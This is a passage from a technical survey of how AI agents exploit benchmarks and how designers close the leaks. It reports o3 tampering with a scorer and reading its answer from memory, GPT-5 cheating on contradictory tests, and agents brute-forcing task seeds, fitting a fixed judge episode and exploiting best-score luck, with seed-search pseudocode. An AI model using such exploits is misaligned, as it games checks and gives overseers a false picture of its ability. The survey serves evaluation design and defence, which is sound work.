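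In one of METR's examples, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and the scorer calculated the correct answer before running the program. The program searched the scorer's active functions for that answer and returned it. This part of the exploit depended on knowing that the answer would already be in memory. The program also tampered with the scorer by disabling the synchronization needed to measure the running time.

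The comparison between the two sets of tasks has several possible confounds. METR mentions that RE-Bench tasks are harder and that the two sets use different scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools. Difficulty does seem to matter, since o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% when Thaman made tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts. That is much less than a 43-fold increase, though RE-Bench may differ from HCAST by more than Thaman's hard tasks differ from the standard ones.

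METR also looked for cheating differently on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, its staff inspected unusually high scores and then read every run in the three task families where they had found cheating, which also turned up many failed attempts. Exploits don't stand out on HCAST because scores can't exceed 1, so METR had another model flag suspicious runs for human review. METR tried both methods on RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model and found five cases in total. The monitoring model caught four, and the search for high scores caught three. Five cases are too few to estimate either method's accuracy, but missing one or two cases in five wouldn't explain a 43-fold difference.

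The mix of tasks may matter more than whether the agent can see the scoring code. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run, so a few tasks could account for much of the average. The published rates come from an earlier version of o3, although METR saw similar results with the released model. Visible scoring code plausibly explains some of the difference in hacking rates, but the comparison can't show how much.

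A better experiment would keep the tasks the same and change only what the agent can see. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) comes close to this. Its tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. With full access to the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of these tasks. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access restored those scores and stopped agents from passing by editing the tests, but agents could still write code that recognizes a test and returns the expected result.

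This experiment supports the part of METR's explanation about visible tests making cheating easier, but it doesn't show that they prime a model to try it. An agent can hardly fit its code to a contradictory test it has never seen, so successful cheating would fall even if the agent were just as willing to cheat.

Special-casing raises the final score only if the grader reuses tests that the agent saw. Thaman illustrates this with a document classifier that looks up the five filenames in the visible tests. It passes all five but gets none of 200 other documents right. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents got close to full marks on visible tests, but Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on held-out tests. The held-out tests combine features and may be harder even for a program without special-casing, so the gap may overstate score inflation.

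*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that agents fitted code to visible tests in 30% of training runs. Those runs solved 51.6% of their tasks, compared with 60.0% overall. Agents may have resorted to this when they were already stuck, so these figures don't show that it lowered their scores.

Hiding the scoring rules may reduce successful exploits without making agents less inclined to try them. In Thaman's multi-step tasks, exploit rates rose sharply once the work included a step that the agent couldn't check because the grader used hidden data or criteria. Thaman interprets this to mean that shortcuts become more attractive when agents can't verify their own work. Agents may also try to discover the hidden rules. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym put much effort into understanding a scorer they couldn't see, according to METR's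 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

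## Recovering the random seed of a generated task

Even if a designer removes the answer file and hides the scoring code, an agent may be able to compute the answers by rerunning the task generator with the same seed. Agents often have the generator, because it is a public library or its code is in the workspace. They then need only the seed, which they may be able to recover from the visible part of the task.

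### How one observation identifies a seed

A pseudorandom number generator is a deterministic program. It stores a number called its state and applies a fixed formula to get each new state and output. The seed sets the first state and therefore determines every output. The outputs look random because they have the statistical properties of random numbers and show no obvious pattern to anyone who doesn't know the seed.

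A toy random number generator might multiply its state by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From the seed 7, it produces 6, 1, 8 and 11. If a task shows an agent the 6 and asks it to predict the next three numbers, the agent can try all sixteen possible seeds and find that only the seed 7 gives a first output of 6. It can then run the generator from that seed to get the answer without any skill at prediction.

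The search looks much the same for a real task:

```
observed = first observation in the real task
for seed in candidate_seeds:
    copy = generate_task(seed)
    if difference(copy.first_observation, observed) < tolerance:
        return copy.hidden_parameters
```

The copy has to make its random draws in the same order as the original, because every draw changes the state. It doesn't matter whether the generator draws the hidden parameters before or after the first observation, since the copy includes both.

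### The bandit probe

Shao and colleagues demonstrated this search on a bandit task from *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The agent writes a program, called a policy, that chooses one of several options ("arms") in each round and receives a reward. The policy sees only the chosen arm's reward, so it has to divide its rounds between trying unfamiliar arms and using the best one so far. In the contextual version, each round starts with a list of numbers, the context vector, and hidden parameters determine how the context affects each arm's reward. The benchmark gives the agent three well-known policies as baselines and measures regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm.

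The harness took its seed from a command-line parameter visible to the agent. One agent hard-coded the seed 42, a number programmers often use. Another searched about 200,000 candidate seeds, rebuilding the first round for each and comparing its context vector with the real one. It accepted a seed when the two agreed to within 10⁻¹². It then used that seed to regenerate the hidden reward parameters and choose the best arm in every round. The score rose from about 0.4 for a genuine policy to 1.0, so G was about 0.6.

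Shao and colleagues don't explain why an agent would search for a visible parameter. Perhaps the agent could see that the harness accepted a seed but didn't know which value the scored run would use.

On MLS-Bench's usual scale, the best baseline scores 0.5 and the theoretical limit, where there is one, scores 1.0. If the reported scores use that scale, the genuine policy did slightly worse than the best of the three known methods, and the seed search did as well as a player who knew the best arm from the start.

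A wrong seed could in principle produce the same context vector by chance. Suppose each number in the vector is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A wrong seed then has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹² of landing within 10⁻¹² of the observed value, on either side. For *N* candidate seeds and a vector of *d* independent numbers, the expected number of false matches is

$$N \times (2 \times 10^{-12})^d$$

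With 200,000 seeds and only one number to compare, the chance of a false match is 4 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 2.5 million searches. With five numbers, it is about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁴. The agent could therefore be practically certain of the seed before choosing its first arm.

This was a test built on purpose, like the load-balancing cache on the same benchmark. It shows that the exploit works but not how often agents try it.

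### A seed search that nobody planned

Agents have also searched for seeds without being told to. In *Software Engineering Agents for Embodied Controller Generation*, Boulet, Hinaut and Moulin-Frier (2025) asked an agent running on GPT-5-mini to write controllers for Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In the harder setting, the controller sees only the part of the map in front of it and must explore to find the rest.

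One of the agent's controllers, for a four-room map, searched for the random seed instead of exploring. It created its own copy of the environment and tried seeds 0 to 199 until the copy's opening view matched the real one exactly. It then planned a path on the copy's full map and made each move in both the copy and the real environment.

This search was less reliable than the one in the bandit probe, because an opening view contains much less information than a vector of precise decimals. If one map in a thousand had the same opening view, the 199 wrong seeds would produce about 0.2 false matches on average. The search also fails if the evaluator's seed is 200 or higher, so the agent relied on whoever wrote the evaluation having chosen small numbers.

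Boulet and colleagues saw such exploits mainly on difficult tasks where the agent found no legitimate solution. On the hardest tasks, most successful trials came from illegitimate controllers. These also include controllers that took the real environment object from the running program's memory, and there is no separate count for seed searches.

Boulet and colleagues then told the agent to write only legitimate controllers, and they rejected code that used unsafe packages such as `inspect`, which lets a program examine its own running code. Illegitimate controllers became much rarer. But banning `inspect` alone wouldn't stop a controller from searching for the seed, because the search needs only a second copy of a public environment.

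### Why a longer seed defeats the search

How long a search takes depends on how many seeds the agent has to try. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) reports a measurement from AI image generation, where the seed determines the noise from which a picture is made. Trying every 32-bit seed of the Mersenne Twister, a common random number generator, took about 140 minutes per image on two server processors, or roughly 511,000 seeds a second. The table applies this speed and the formula above to three sets of candidate seeds.

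| Candidate seeds | Time to try them all | False matches, one number compared | False matches, four numbers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.4 seconds | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁴² |
| 2³² (about 4.3 × 10⁹) | 140 minutes | 0.009 | 7 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) | 2 × 10²⁵ years | 7 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

Rebuilding a whole task takes longer than generating image noise, so an agent's search would probably be slower. But many agents can work for hours, and a 32-bit search is easy to split among processors. With 2¹²⁸ seeds, four numbers would still be enough to recognize the right one, but a billion machines working at the measured speed would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ years to find it.

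Generating a long seed takes almost no effort. NumPy's *Bit generators*, part of the manual for Python's main numerical library, suggests using `secrets.randbits(128)` to get a 128-bit number from the operating system's secure random source. In a 2020 mailing-list post, *reseed random generator (1.19)*, NumPy developer Robert Kern says that seeds longer than this bring no benefit by default, because NumPy's seeding routine is limited internally to 128 bits. Shao and colleagues recommend the same kind of source for the bandit task.

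The designer has to draw the seed at random and keep it out of command lines, logs and folder names. An agent will try common choices such as 42 early on, however many bits the seed has. Even with a good seed, an agent that sees enough raw output from an ordinary random number generator may be able to work out the generator's internal state without searching for the seed. Designers can guard against this with a cryptographic generator, which is built so that past outputs don't help anyone predict later ones.

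### Fitting a reused seed without finding it

A secret seed can still distort a score if the grader reuses it. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed team, gives agents at least 12 hours per task and lets them submit work repeatedly to a separate judge. In one task, the agent writes a controller that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk. During development, the judge scored each controller on a single episode with a fixed seed, so every submission faced identical conditions.

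One controller scored 301.5 on the judge's episode in the difficult version of the task but averaged about 12 over 100 other episodes. It had evidently learned to cope with that episode rather than to walk in general. In another run, the agent adjusted a small hand-written controller directly against the judge's scoring formula.

The agent can use either approach without knowing the seed's value, because it only has to keep the changes that raise the score. A 128-bit seed would have made no difference, because the judge would still have presented the same episode every time.

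The difference of about 290 points shows that the judge's score was a poor measure of the controller's ability. This difference isn't exactly G, because an agent that faced varied episodes from the start might have built a more general controller and averaged well above 12.

*EdgeBench* responded by scoring such tasks over a hidden set of seeds. If a controller gets 301.5 on one episode and averages 12 on 99 others, its average is about 14.9, so fitting one episode gains little. An agent can still gradually fit a fixed set of hidden episodes if it receives enough scores as feedback. Drawing new episodes for every submission prevents this.

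Using several seeds is a weaker defense against a seed search. Lyu and colleagues require several seeds for MLS-Bench tasks with noisy scores, which makes the measurements more stable. But a policy that can recover one seed from the first context vector can repeat the search for the next seed. To stop both exploits, designers need seeds that are hard to guess and episodes that the agent can't practice on.

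### When new seeds reward luck

An agent can also exploit fresh randomness if its best score counts. In another *EdgeBench* task, the agent wrote a program to play NetHack, a dungeon game with a large element of chance. The agent realized that more variable results would improve its chances of one very good evaluation, so it removed a fixed random seed. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484.

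Submitting the same program 311 times would produce the same score each time if every source of randomness were fixed, but without a fixed seed, each submission draws a new score. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that one draw scores *x* or less, the probability that all *n* draws do so is *F*(*x*)ⁿ. A score that a program reaches once in a hundred attempts therefore has a chance of 1 − 0.99³¹¹, or about 96%, of appearing at least once in 311 submissions.

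For scores that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *n* independent draws is

$$E[\max] = \mu + c_n\sigma$$

where *cₙ* grows slowly with the number of draws. The next table uses the NetHack mean of 484 and an assumed standard deviation of 350.

| Attempts | *cₙ* | Expected best score | Expected average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 484 | 484 |
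| 10 | 1.54 | about 1,020 | 484 |
| 100 | 2.51 | about 1,360 | 484 |
| 311 | 2.89 | about 1,500 | 484 |

A program that averages 484 points could thus reach a best score of about 1,500 by luck alone. Luck may not explain the whole difference, though. The agent may have improved its program over time, early failures may have lowered the mean, and real game scores are unlikely to be normally distributed. *EdgeBench* doesn't publish the full distribution of scores, so readers can't tell how much of the difference came from luck and how much from skill.

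The formula also shows why removing the seed made sense for the agent. With 311 attempts, adding 100 points to the standard deviation raises the expected best score by 289, while adding 100 points to the mean raises it by only 100. The agent could therefore gain from a change that made its program play worse on average, if the change also made the scores vary enough.

Averaging the scores removes this incentive, because the expected value of the average stays at μ however many attempts the agent makes. The score from a single attempt chosen in advance also has an expected value of μ, but it is noisier. In *Twin* (2026), for example, an agent gets one scored run at each of 25 unfamiliar games, so it can't discard bad results.

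A benchmark may have good reasons to use the best score. *EdgeBench* measures learning over time, and its main curves plot the best result so far, so a failed experiment doesn't lower the agent's score. It limits the effect of luck through submission budgets and waiting periods, which reduce *n*, and by scoring each submission over many hidden seeds, which reduces σ. In the NetHack example, averaging each submission over 100 independent games would cut the standard deviation from 350 to 35, and the expected best of 311 would exceed the mean by about 100 points instead of 1,000. A benchmark could also let the agent use the feedback to choose its best program, then score that program once on new seeds.

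Boulet and colleagues openly report an expected maximum, called best@k. They run 30 trials per task, test each resulting controller on 20 episodes, and estimate the best success rate among five trials. This is a reasonable estimate of what a user could get by trying five times and keeping the best result, but it includes some luck. If five controllers each had a true success rate of 0.5, their expected best@5 on 20 episodes would be about 0.63, even though the one selected would still succeed only half the time in later use.

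### Keeping secret seeds reproducible

Designers fix seeds deliberately. Lyu and colleagues list fixed seeds, along with locked software versions, as part of making MLS-Bench reproducible. Fixed seeds also make comparisons fairer, because every model gets the same easy and hard instances.

A designer can keep most of these benefits by hiding the seeds during the evaluation and publishing them afterwards. The designer can test every model in a round on the same hidden instances, and outsiders can regenerate those instances once the seeds are public. But outsiders have to trust that the designer didn't replace the seeds after seeing the results.

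A hash can remove the need for that trust. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it is infeasible to find different data with the same code. The designer publishes the hash of the seed before the evaluation and the seed afterwards, and anyone can check that they match. The seed again has to be long, because an agent could hash all 2³² possible 32-bit seeds and look for the published code. *Twin* uses this technique for a different purpose, to commit the agent to a prediction before each action.

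Once the seeds are public, they can't be used for another secret test, so the next round needs new instances, which may happen to be easier or harder. Suppose scores vary between instances with a standard deviation of 0.2 and each round has 50 instances. The difference between two rounds would then have a standard deviation of 0.04 even if the model hadn't changed, which is enough to obscure a small improvement. The designer can use more instances or rerun older models on the new ones, but both take more computing time.

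Publishing the seed may not be enough to repeat a run. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) replays archived runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. Because the declared seed, 123, doesn't specify when the harness should reset the random number generator, the study tests two versions. One uses only the declared settings, and the other also resets the generator to 123 before every recorded interaction. A program that draws a random number in each interaction would get different numbers in the first version and could get the same number every time in the second. A designer who publishes seeds should also publish the generator code, its version and the points at which the harness resets it.

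Some agent runs can't be reproduced exactly, even with complete information about the environment. The games in *Twin* are deterministic, but its agent uses a hosted model that doesn't let users set a seed, so nobody can make it generate exactly the same text again. *Twin* publishes all the agent's actions and committed predictions, and outsiders can replay the 25 runs one action at a time. For agents like this, keeping the environment's seed secret until the end of the evaluation does little to reduce reproducibility, because nobody could rerun the agent exactly even with the seed.

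## Variable order and variance in simulated causal data

The way a task generator builds its data can leave patterns that reveal the answers, even when the seed is secret and every instance is new. Researchers have studied such patterns closely in causal discovery, which relies heavily on tests with simulated data.

Causal discovery means working out which variables cause which from observations, without experiments. An algorithm receives a table with one column per variable, such as rainfall, river level and crop yield. It returns a graph with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, and the arrows can't form a loop. Real datasets with an agreed causal graph are rare, so researchers simulate data. A program generates a random graph, gives each arrow a weight, and computes each variable as a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. The grader then compares the algorithm's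 graph with the one the program generated.

Finding the direction of the arrows is often the hardest part, because the correlation between two variables, such as rainfall and river level, is the same in both directions. The correlations among all the variables settle some directions but not others. For example, the chain A → B → C and its reverse can produce exactly the same data if the noise is normally distributed and its size is unknown. An algorithm that gets such directions right is using other information, which may come from the generator.

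### Columns in causal order

Shao and colleagues built a test of this kind on MLS-Bench, which they also used for the bandit probe. The generator wrote the columns in causal order, so each variable came after all its causes. The agent's code allowed only earlier columns as possible causes, and the score rose from 0.018 to 0.639.

A graph with four variables shows what the agent gained:

$$X_1 \to X_2,\quad X_1 \to X_3,\quad X_2 \to X_4,\quad X_3 \to X_4$$

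There are 543 possible loop-free graphs on four labelled variables. If the columns are in causal order, each of the six pairs has either a forward arrow or none, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 graphs. Ordinary regression can then find the right one by regressing each variable on all the earlier ones. For example, if the true arrows are X₁→X₂, X₁→X₃, X₂→X₄ and X₃→X₄, then with enough data the coefficient of X₂ in the regression for X₃ and that of X₁ in the regression for X₄ are close to zero, and the other four coefficients correspond to the four arrows.

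Without the column order, the data still show that X₂ and X₃ both point to X₄. They don't show the direction of the two arrows that involve X₁, because X₂ → X₁ → X₃ and its reverse would fit just as well. The algorithm has no basis for choosing among the three graphs that remain.

The designer can fix this by shuffling the columns and relabeling the answer to match. If the new order is X₃, X₁, X₄, X₂, the agent's code can find only X₁ → X₂ and X₃ → X₄, because the other two arrows now run from a later column to an earlier one. It will also report false arrows, such as one from X₃ to X₁. Only two of the 24 possible orders put every cause before its effects. The designer also has to rename the columns, or an agent could sort the names to restore the original order.

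Shuffling the variables takes almost no effort and is an ordinary step in simulating causal data. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (Reisach, Tami and colleagues, 2023) includes it in its procedure for drawing random graphs and credits it to the 2018 paper that introduced NOTEARS, a well-known causal discovery algorithm. *FoundCause* (2026), which trains a model to do causal discovery, shuffles the variables in every training batch so the model can't learn to rely on their order. *Composable Causality* (2026), *CausalArena* (2026) and other recent work look for less obvious patterns.

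The score inflation in the MLS-Bench case is less certain than the mechanism. Shao and colleagues give the inflation, G, as 0.621 and say the comparison uses a shuffled or otherwise leak-free generator. But they also describe the rise from 0.018 as a jump within a single turn of the agent's work. If 0.018 was the score of an earlier attempt that barely worked, part of the difference came from replacing a bad method with a working one.

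An algorithm can benefit from column order even if its author never considered it. In *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, Kitson and Constantinou (2022) tested common algorithms on 16 networks with 8 to 109 variables. Column order often affected accuracy more than sample size or the algorithm's settings. The effect was strongest for hill-climbing, which starts with no arrows and repeatedly makes the single change that most improves the fit. When both directions of an arrow fit equally well, column order can determine which one the algorithm picks. If the algorithm breaks ties by treating the earlier column as the cause, it will score higher on data whose columns were left in causal order.

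### Variance that grows from cause to effect

Shuffling moves the columns but doesn't change the values in them. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that the spread of those values can also reveal the causal order. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph of arrows without loops.)

Their simplest example has two variables. A consists only of noise, and B is A multiplied by a weight *w*, plus noise of its own:

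$$A = N_A, \qquad B = wA + N_B$$

The two noise terms are independent, so their contributions to the variance of B add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(N_A) + \mathrm{Var}(N_B)$$

B therefore has a larger variance than A whenever

$$(1 - w^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(N_A) < \mathrm{Var}(N_B)$$

If both noise terms have variance 1 and *w* is 0.8, A has variance 1 and B has variance 0.64 + 1 = 1.64, so sorting the variables by increasing variance puts the cause first. This works for any nonzero weight if B's noise variance is at least as large as A's, and for any weight above 1 or below −1 regardless of the noise. It can fail when the weight is small and A's noise variance is larger than B's. For example, if *w* is 0.5 and the noise variances are 4 for A and 1 for B, A has variance 4 and B has variance 0.25 × 4 + 1 = 2, so sorting gives the wrong direction.

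An algorithm can use this pattern without sorting anything. NOTEARS looks for the graph with the smallest squared prediction error. In the example with *w* = 0.8, the true graph leaves A unexplained, which gives an error of 1, and predicts B with an error of 1, for a total of 2. The reversed graph leaves B unexplained, which gives an error of 1.64, and predicts A with an error of about 0.61, for a total of 2.25, so NOTEARS chooses the true graph. If the researcher records A in a unit ten times smaller, its variance becomes 100, and the totals become 101 for the true graph and about 62.6 for the reversed one. NOTEARS then chooses the reversed graph, although only the unit has changed.

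In larger graphs, variance tends to build up because each variable combines variation from its causes with its own noise. If every weight and noise variance in the four-variable graph is 1, X₁ has variance 1, and X₂ and X₃ each have variance 2. X₄ has variance 7. X₁ affects it by two routes, so its influence doubles and contributes 2² = 4, and the noise terms of X₂, X₃ and X₄ contribute 1 each. If the two routes had opposite signs and the influence of X₁ cancelled completely, X₄ would still have variance 3. Exact cancellation is also unlikely when a program draws the weights independently.

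Reisach and colleagues measure the pattern with what they call varsortability, the fraction of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, 0 means it gives the reverse, and 0.5 is what random sorting would give. Their code counts several paths between the same two variables only once if the paths have the same length, so the example has five paths. Variance rises along all of them, so varsortability is 1. If a change of unit raised the variance of X₁ to 5, the paths from X₁ to X₂ and X₃ would go from higher to lower variance, and varsortability would fall to 3/5.

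Common simulation settings produce varsortability values close to 1. Programs often draw weights uniformly between 0.5 and 2 and give them random signs. Two thirds of that range lies above 1, so if a cause and its effect have no other connection, the effect has the larger variance with a probability of at least 2/3. If the cause also has no causes of its own and the noise standard deviations lie between 0.5 and 2, the probability exceeds 0.93. Average varsortability was above 0.94 in the simulated linear graphs of Reisach and colleagues, and above 0.71 in common nonlinear ones.

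### A baseline that only sorts and regresses

Reisach and colleagues wrote a short program called *sortnregress* to find out how much an algorithm could gain from variance alone. It sorts the variables by increasing variance, regresses each one on all those before it, and uses a penalty to drop weak connections. It uses only the variance order to decide the direction of each connection.

They compared the baseline with established algorithms on simulated graphs of 10, 30 and 50 variables, with 1,000 observations each. They counted the arrows that each algorithm would have to add, remove or reverse to get the true graph, and its wrong conclusions about the effects of changing a variable. The baseline matched NOTEARS and a related algorithm, GOLEM. Earlier work had reported remarkably good results for both on this kind of data.

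The researchers also standardized the data, because algorithms can get matching scores without using the same information. They subtracted each variable's mean and divided by its standard deviation, which gave every variable a variance of 1. The baseline then did no better than a version that ordered the variables at random. NOTEARS also did much worse than before, as did a simple greedy search that used the same squared-error measure. The greedy search's decline suggests that the squared error, rather than NOTEARS's way of searching, makes an algorithm sensitive to variance.

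The drop may still overstate what NOTEARS gained from variance order, because standardizing also makes the noise very uneven, as Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024) point out in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*. Variables far down the graph have large variances, so dividing by their standard deviations leaves them with little noise. Squared error works best when noise levels are similar. The researchers ran tests that kept the rising variances but changed the noise levels, and concluded that the lost variance order may not be the only cause of the drop.

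The pattern also affected the NeurIPS 2019 Causality 4 Climate contest, where ordinary regression on the raw data beat specialized causal discovery algorithms because large coefficients indicated real causal links. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (Herman, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's data as strongly varsortable.

This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. NOTEARS uses a common measure of error, and the simulations draw their weights from ranges chosen for convenience. An agent on a causal discovery benchmark could select NOTEARS because it is well known, which would look like an ordinary choice of method in its transcript, and get a high score without opening a grading file, reading the generator's code or calculating any variances.

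The score would be less misleading if effects also had larger variances than their causes in real data. Herman and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect this, because the number of causes upstream of a variable depends on what researchers decide to record. If they leave out the first variable in a chain with variances 1, 2 and 3, the second becomes the start of the chain but still has a variance of 2. There is little evidence from real data. Reisach and colleagues measured a varsortability of 0.57 in a dataset on protein signals in cells, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and found no algorithm that was consistently best.

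### What remains after standardizing

Standardizing removes the differences in variance but not the relationships between variables. The table shows a chain A → B → C in which all weights and noise variances are 1. R² is the fraction of a variable's variance explained by a regression on the other two.

| Variable | Variance before standardizing | Share of variance from its own noise | Correlation with its direct cause | R² |
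|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | none | 0.50 |
| B | 2 | 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| C | 3 | 1/3 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Standardizing sets every variance to 1 but leaves the last three columns unchanged. Each new noise term is a smaller part of a growing total, so neighboring variables become more strongly correlated further down the chain. An algorithm can guess the chain's direction by checking which way the correlations increase.

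Reisach and colleagues tested such a rule on standardized chains with weights between 0.5 and 2 in magnitude. It found the correct direction in 73% of chains with three variables and 97% of chains with ten, compared with 50% for random guessing. With weights between 0.1 and 0.9, it was right only about 56% of the time for either length, so the rule's accuracy depends heavily on how the generator draws its weights.

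In 2023, Reisach and colleagues extended this idea from chains to general graphs, sorting variables by R². Changing a variable's unit doesn't affect its R², so standardizing the data doesn't prevent this. The method can get the order wrong because a variable's effects, and not only its causes, help to predict it. In the table, for example, B has a higher R² than C, so sorting would put them in the wrong order. R² still tends to rise along the causal order in larger simulated graphs.

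A version of the baseline that sorts by R² was tested on 1,000 standardized datasets with 20 variables each. Half came from graphs with arrows placed uniformly at random, and half from graphs in which a few variables have many connections. On the first half, the baseline matched or beat FGES, an established search algorithm, when R² followed the causal order almost perfectly. On the second half, it beat both FGES and PC, an algorithm based on statistical tests of independence, except where R² was least informative.

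### Repairing the generator

Ormaniec and colleagues move the standardization inside the generator, which rescales each variable before using it to compute the next. In the chain, B starts with a variance of 2, but the generator reduces it to 1 before computing C. C then also has a variance of 2 before rescaling, half of which comes from its own noise. Both correlations between neighbors are now 0.71, so they are the same whichever end of the chain one starts from.

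They also proved how much this matters for graphs that contain no loops even when the arrows' directions are ignored. Suppose an algorithm knows that the noise variances were equal and that every weight was larger than 1 in absolute value. If the designer standardizes the data afterwards, the algorithm can work out all but at most one of the otherwise ambiguous directions in each connected group of such arrows. If the standardization happens inside the generator and the noise is normally distributed, knowing the weights' range settles none of them. This guarantee doesn't cover every graph, so the method doesn't make causal discovery impossible in general.

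On data from the repaired generator, sorting by variance or by R² lost its advantage, and so did AVICI, a neural network trained on simulated examples to do causal discovery. AVICI's training rewarded any pattern that improved its predictions, so it could learn to use rising correlations without being programmed to, and the public version was trained on data standardized in the old way. *FoundCause* standardizes its training inputs as well as shuffling them, and most of the statistics it computes from pairs of variables don't depend on scale.

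Other repairs have introduced new patterns. Herman and colleagues found that R² tends to fall along the causal order in dense graphs from the generator of Ormaniec and colleagues. Another method, which gives every effect equal amounts of noise and inherited variance, produced a reversed R² pattern as strong as the one in the original simulations. An algorithm could exploit either pattern by sorting variables from highest to lowest R².

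Herman and colleagues don't think a generator should remove every such pattern. A common cause is easy to predict because several effects carry information about it, while a common effect always contains some noise that its causes can't explain. Real data should therefore also show some tendency for causes to have a higher R². Their own generator preserves this tendency but keeps variance unrelated to causal order.

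The choice of generator also changes which algorithm appears best. In their comparison, NOTEARS led on the standard simulations but dropped sharply on every alternative, where a search algorithm called BOSS usually came first. BOSS also lost accuracy on the alternatives, and its lead was smaller on their generator than on the other repaired ones. A benchmark that uses only one generator may therefore rank algorithms partly by how well they suit that generator's patterns.

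*CausalArena* varies the generator instead. Its 1,000 configurations cover ten families of graphs, 16 kinds of causal mechanism and 15 kinds of noise. This makes it harder for an algorithm to succeed with a rule that works for only one combination, although a pattern common to all of them would remain. *Composable Causality*, a toolkit for simulated time series, describes a generator artifact that didn't show up in any aggregate score and that its developers found only by measuring for it directly. They expect that other artifacts remain and include their checks in the toolkit to make them easier to find.

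## Planted solutions and surface features that point to the answer

Many task generators, including the simulators of causal data, choose the answer first and build the problem around it. This guarantees that the problem has a solution, but it can also leave slight patterns in the problem that point to that solution. Computer scientists analyzed this effect about twenty years ago in 3-SAT, a standard test problem for search algorithms.

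### How a hidden answer tilts a 3-SAT formula

A 3-SAT formula has variables that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. For example, the clause "x or not y or z" holds if x is true, y is false, or z is true. The solver has to find an assignment, a choice of true or false for every variable, that makes all the clauses hold.

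A formula made of randomly chosen clauses almost certainly has no solution if it has more than about 4.27 clauses per variable. Many fast solvers can't prove that a formula is unsolvable, so when one fails, the tester can't tell whether it missed a solution or none exists. An exhaustive solver could filter out the unsolvable formulas, but only if they are small. Designers therefore plant a solution. The generator picks a hidden assignment, draws random clauses, and rejects any clause that the assignment doesn't satisfy.

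Suppose the hidden assignment makes x, y and z all true. Each variable in a clause can appear with or without a "not", so there are 2³ = 8 possible clauses with these three variables. The assignment violates only "not x or not y or not z", so the generator keeps the other seven. In those seven, x appears four times without a "not" and three times with one. A literal in the finished formula therefore agrees with the hidden answer 4/7 of the time, or about 57%, instead of half.

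An agent can exploit this by counting. It sets each variable to true if the variable appears more often without a "not", and to false otherwise. At 5.5 clauses per variable, the average variable appears 3 × 5.5 = 16.5 times. About 9.4 of those appearances agree with the hidden answer and 7.1 disagree, an average lead of 2.36 votes. The lead varies from one variable to another with a standard deviation of about √16.5 = 4.06. If a coin toss settles ties, the majority is right with a probability of roughly

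$$\Phi\left(\frac{2.36}{4.06}\right) = \Phi(0.58) \approx 0.72$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. In a formula with 200 variables, the vote sets about 144 correctly, compared with 100 for random guessing. That isn't a solution, but it gives a search program a good place to start.

The same calculation for *r* clauses per variable gives Φ(√(3*r*)/7):

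| Clauses per variable | Average appearances of a variable | Variables the vote sets correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 4.25 | 12.75 | 69% |
| 5.5 | 16.5 | 72% |
| 20 | 60 | 87% |
| 60 | 180 | 97% |

A designer might add clauses to make the problem more demanding, but each new clause also gives away a little more of the answer.

### Two ways to balance the literals

*Hiding Satisfying Assignments* (Achlioptas, Jia and Moore) proposed hiding two opposite solutions. Its generator rejects any clause violated by the hidden assignment or by its complement, which reverses every variable. In the example, it also rejects "x or y or z", because the complement makes all three variables false. Six patterns remain, and x appears in three of them with a "not" and in three without, so the vote favors neither value of x.

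Jia, Moore and Strain (2005), in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, kept a single hidden assignment and made some clauses rarer. If *t* of a clause's three literals agree with the hidden assignment, the generator picks that clause with a probability proportional to *q*ᵗ, where *q* is less than 1. There are three patterns with one agreeing literal, three with two and one with three, so the share of literals that agree is

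$$\frac{1\cdot 3q + 2\cdot 3q^2 + 3\cdot q^3}{3\,(3q + 3q^2 + q^3)} = \frac{1 + 2q + q^2}{3 + 3q + q^2}$$

With *q* = 1, this equals the original 4/7. Setting it to 1/2 gives *q*² + *q* − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. At that value, 57% of clauses have one agreeing literal, 35% have two and 7% have three.

Both teams tested their formulas on solvers that work in different ways. zChaff searches exhaustively, guessing values and backing up when it meets a contradiction. Survey propagation passes numerical messages between clauses and variables to estimate each variable's value. WalkSAT starts from a random assignment and changes one variable at a time, sometimes at random and sometimes because the change looks like an improvement.

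| Formula | Literals that agree | Difficulty for zChaff | Survey propagation succeeds up to | WalkSAT's time at 5.5 clauses per variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden assignment | 4/7 | Much easier than random formulas | 5.6 clauses per variable | Polynomial |
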